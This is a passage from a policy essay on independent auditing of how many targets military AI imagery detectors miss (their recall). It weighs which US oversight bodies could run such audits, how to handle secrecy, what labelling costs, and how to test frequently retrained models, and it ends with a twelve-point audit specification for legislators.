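The Pentagon's operational test office has the most suitable mandate. Federal law defines operational testing as field testing under realistic combat conditions to find out whether equipment is effective when typical users operate it. That definition covers a detector and its analysts together, though it doesn't mention recall. The office is independent of the programmes it tests and reports to Congress as well as to the Secretary of Defense. But in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff by about half, to 46 people, and to end its contractor support. It would probably need more people to run regular audits of detectors that change every few weeks.

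The Pentagon's AI office issues test guidance that can help programmes choose measures and design tests. Because the office also promotes the use of AI across the department, it is better placed to write the test method than to judge the results.

Inspectors general have more independence and strong rights to records. The Defense Department has one, and NGA has its own. The Secretary of Defense can stop an audit by the department's inspector general on national security grounds, but Congress then receives the reasons. Presidents can also dismiss inspectors general, and President Trump dismissed the department's in January 2025, along with more than a dozen others.

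The Government Accountability Office (GAO) works for Congress, so neither the Pentagon nor the president can order it to drop an audit. But its access to intelligence records is weak, because it can't sue for records about activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence. It depends on agencies to provide those records voluntarily.

All of these bodies could try to measure a detector's recall under existing law, though no law requires them to. A congressional committee can ask GAO for an audit by letter, and an inspector general can start one without being asked. It may be best for the operational test office to draw and label the samples, and for GAO to check the design and report to Congress. The test office has more experience with military equipment, and GAO has less to fear from an unwelcome result.

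### Secrecy

*Determination of the Chief Management Officer* (Hershman, 2018) sets out the official case against disclosure and exempted Maven from freedom-of-information requests. Lisa Hershman, then the Pentagon's acting chief management officer, applied the exemption to information about algorithm testing, accreditation, performance metrics and relative weaknesses. She argued that such information, "individually or in the aggregate", would help an adversary find vulnerabilities, disrupt operations and endanger lives. She acknowledged some value in releasing it but judged the risk greater.

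When asked for records about Google's role in Maven, the Pentagon withheld all of the roughly 5,000 pages it had. The legal basis was the U.S. Code's *Treatment under Freedom of Information Act of certain critical infrastructure security information*, which lets the Secretary of Defense exempt such information by written determination. The Intercept (2019) found the exemption reasonable for information about a toxic chemical store but hard to believe for documents about software development. Steven Aftergood, who directed a project on government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, doubted that every page was unfit for release.

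A federal judge later ruled that the department hadn't adequately explained how the request involved critical infrastructure, according to Mealey's *DOD Must Explain FOIA Exemption In AI Usage Case, Judge Says* (2024). The judge denied both sides' requests for summary judgment, so the ruling didn't order the release of the pages. It also didn't establish that publishing performance figures would be safe.

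Hershman's concern is justified for detailed results. An enemy could use a table of recall by vehicle, terrain and viewing angle to decide which launchers to move and where to park them. Even a single recall figure could help an enemy if it were published often enough. If an army issued new camouflage nets in March and the detector's published recall dropped in April, the army would learn that its nets work.

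Readers can also combine several harmless-looking figures to work out a sensitive one. If an agency publishes that its detector found 700 of 1,000 trucks and launchers, and elsewhere that it found 684 of the 950 trucks, anyone can subtract to learn that it found only 16 of the 50 launchers. Whoever clears figures for release therefore has to check each one against everything already public.

None of this is a reason to avoid measuring recall or to withhold the figures from analysts and commanders, who need to know when an unflagged area may still contain a launcher. The exemption limits what the public can obtain by request, but it doesn't stop cleared auditors or congressional committees from seeing the full results.

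The agency could publish recall once a year as a broad range, such as "60 to 80 percent of vehicles", several months after the imagery was taken. An enemy couldn't use that to hide a particular launcher. But if recall were very low, even a broad range might reveal that ordinary concealment works. The agency could then give the rest to Congress and publish only the size of the audit and the name of the auditor, so that the public would at least know somebody had counted the missed objects.

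### The cost of labelling

Labelling takes skilled people away from other work. Albon reports that Whitworth wanted more money for labelling in 2025, although Federal News Network (2024) had already reported a $700 million competition for data-labelling work at NGA.

A basic audit would use little of that capacity. At the speed of the whale search, one person needs about 37 hours to search 500 tiles. If searching land takes twice as long and two people search every tile, the total is about 150 hours. That is 1.4 percent of the hours a team of 20 works in a quarter, at 40 hours a week each. If labour costs $100 an hour, one percent of $700 million would pay for more than 450 such audits. Funding alone doesn't supply more cleared analysts, but less experienced labellers could do the first search and leave the disputed objects to experts.

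Search time rises quickly when users want detailed results. To find about 30 tiles with missed vehicles in each of four types of terrain, at the miss rate in the earlier example, people would have to search about 4,600 tiles, which would take nearly 1,400 hours under the same assumptions. Finding rare launchers would take far longer, so auditors should use planted targets for them. Congress should name the few classes and types of terrain that matter most, because agencies would have a good reason to refuse a demand for recall figures on everything.

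An office's labour also produces training data. When the auditor retires a set of tiles from testing, the developers can train on the missed vehicles in them.

### Models that change every few weeks

Developers can replace a detector before an audit of it is finished. During the war in Ukraine, contractors retrained some of Maven's algorithms overnight. The pressure for speed is growing. NGA has set up a Rapid Capabilities Office to cut purchasing times from years to weeks, according to SpaceWatch.Global. The House Armed Services Committee has proposed a framework for deploying AI models rapidly.

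Once people have searched a tile in full, the auditor can reuse their labels to test any later version of the detector and count its misses within hours. The sample must include both flagged and unflagged tiles, because the new version will flag different ones. The auditor also has to record each tile's original chance of selection and weight the results accordingly. Developers must not see these tiles while they are in use, or they could train the detector to do well on them.

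The auditor should keep adding new tiles, because old ones can't be used to test how well the detector works in this week's snow. Suppose people search 50 unflagged tiles a week and find an average of 1.3 missed vehicles. One week's sample is too small to estimate recall, but it can be enough to detect a collapse. If vehicles turn up independently, five or more misses would occur by chance in about one week in a hundred. If that average quadrupled, the sample would contain five or more misses in about 59 percent of weeks, so the office would probably notice within two weeks. Vehicles that park together would cause more false warnings, which the auditor could reduce by counting tiles with a miss instead of missed vehicles.

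Audits don't have to delay an urgent update. If a detector is failing in snow, a commander may reasonably use a new version before anybody has measured its recall. The screen should then show that the recall is unknown, and the auditor should test the new version on the hidden tiles as soon as possible.

### A specification for legislators and inspectors

The numbers below are starting points, which an agency and its auditor can adjust for the imagery they handle.

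1. These rules apply to every detector whose results help analysts or commanders with warning or targeting.
2. The agency logs every tile or video segment it receives, with the model version, the threshold and filters in force, and whether processing finished.
3. The agency keeps discarded candidates, analysts' verdicts, a record of what their screens displayed, and a copy of each model version for three years. It keeps unflagged imagery for at least 90 days and audited imagery for three years.
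4. The auditor is independent of the vendor, the programme office and the agency's head, and has the clearances and legal right to see all these records.
5. Before drawing a sample, the auditor writes down what counts as a missed object and registers the audit plan with the congressional committees.
6. Every month, the auditor draws a random sample from the processing log, including flagged tiles and masked areas. Two people who can't see the detector's boxes search each tile in full.
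7. At least once a year, the auditor tests rare classes with planted targets, and tests analysts and detector together.
8. Every quarter, the auditor reports recall for each priority class and type of terrain, with a 95 percent range, the number of tiles searched and the number of misses found. The report gives separate figures for the detector, for analysts working with it, and for imagery that nobody processed. Where nobody has looked for misses, the report gives recall as "not measured".
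9. The auditor runs each new model version on hidden, fully searched tiles before the agency uses it. In an emergency the agency may use it first, with a notice on the screen, and the auditor tests it within 30 days.
10. Users can see the latest recall figures for their class and terrain, and a map of the ground that the detector has and hasn't searched.
11. The agency sets a minimum recall for each priority class in advance. If recall falls below it, the agency warns users within a week and assigns analysts to search a share of the unflagged imagery.
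12. The congressional committees receive every result. The public receives a yearly summary with the auditor's name, the size of the audit and a broad range for overall recall. An official outside the programme may remove a figure from the public summary, but has to give the committees the reason in writing.
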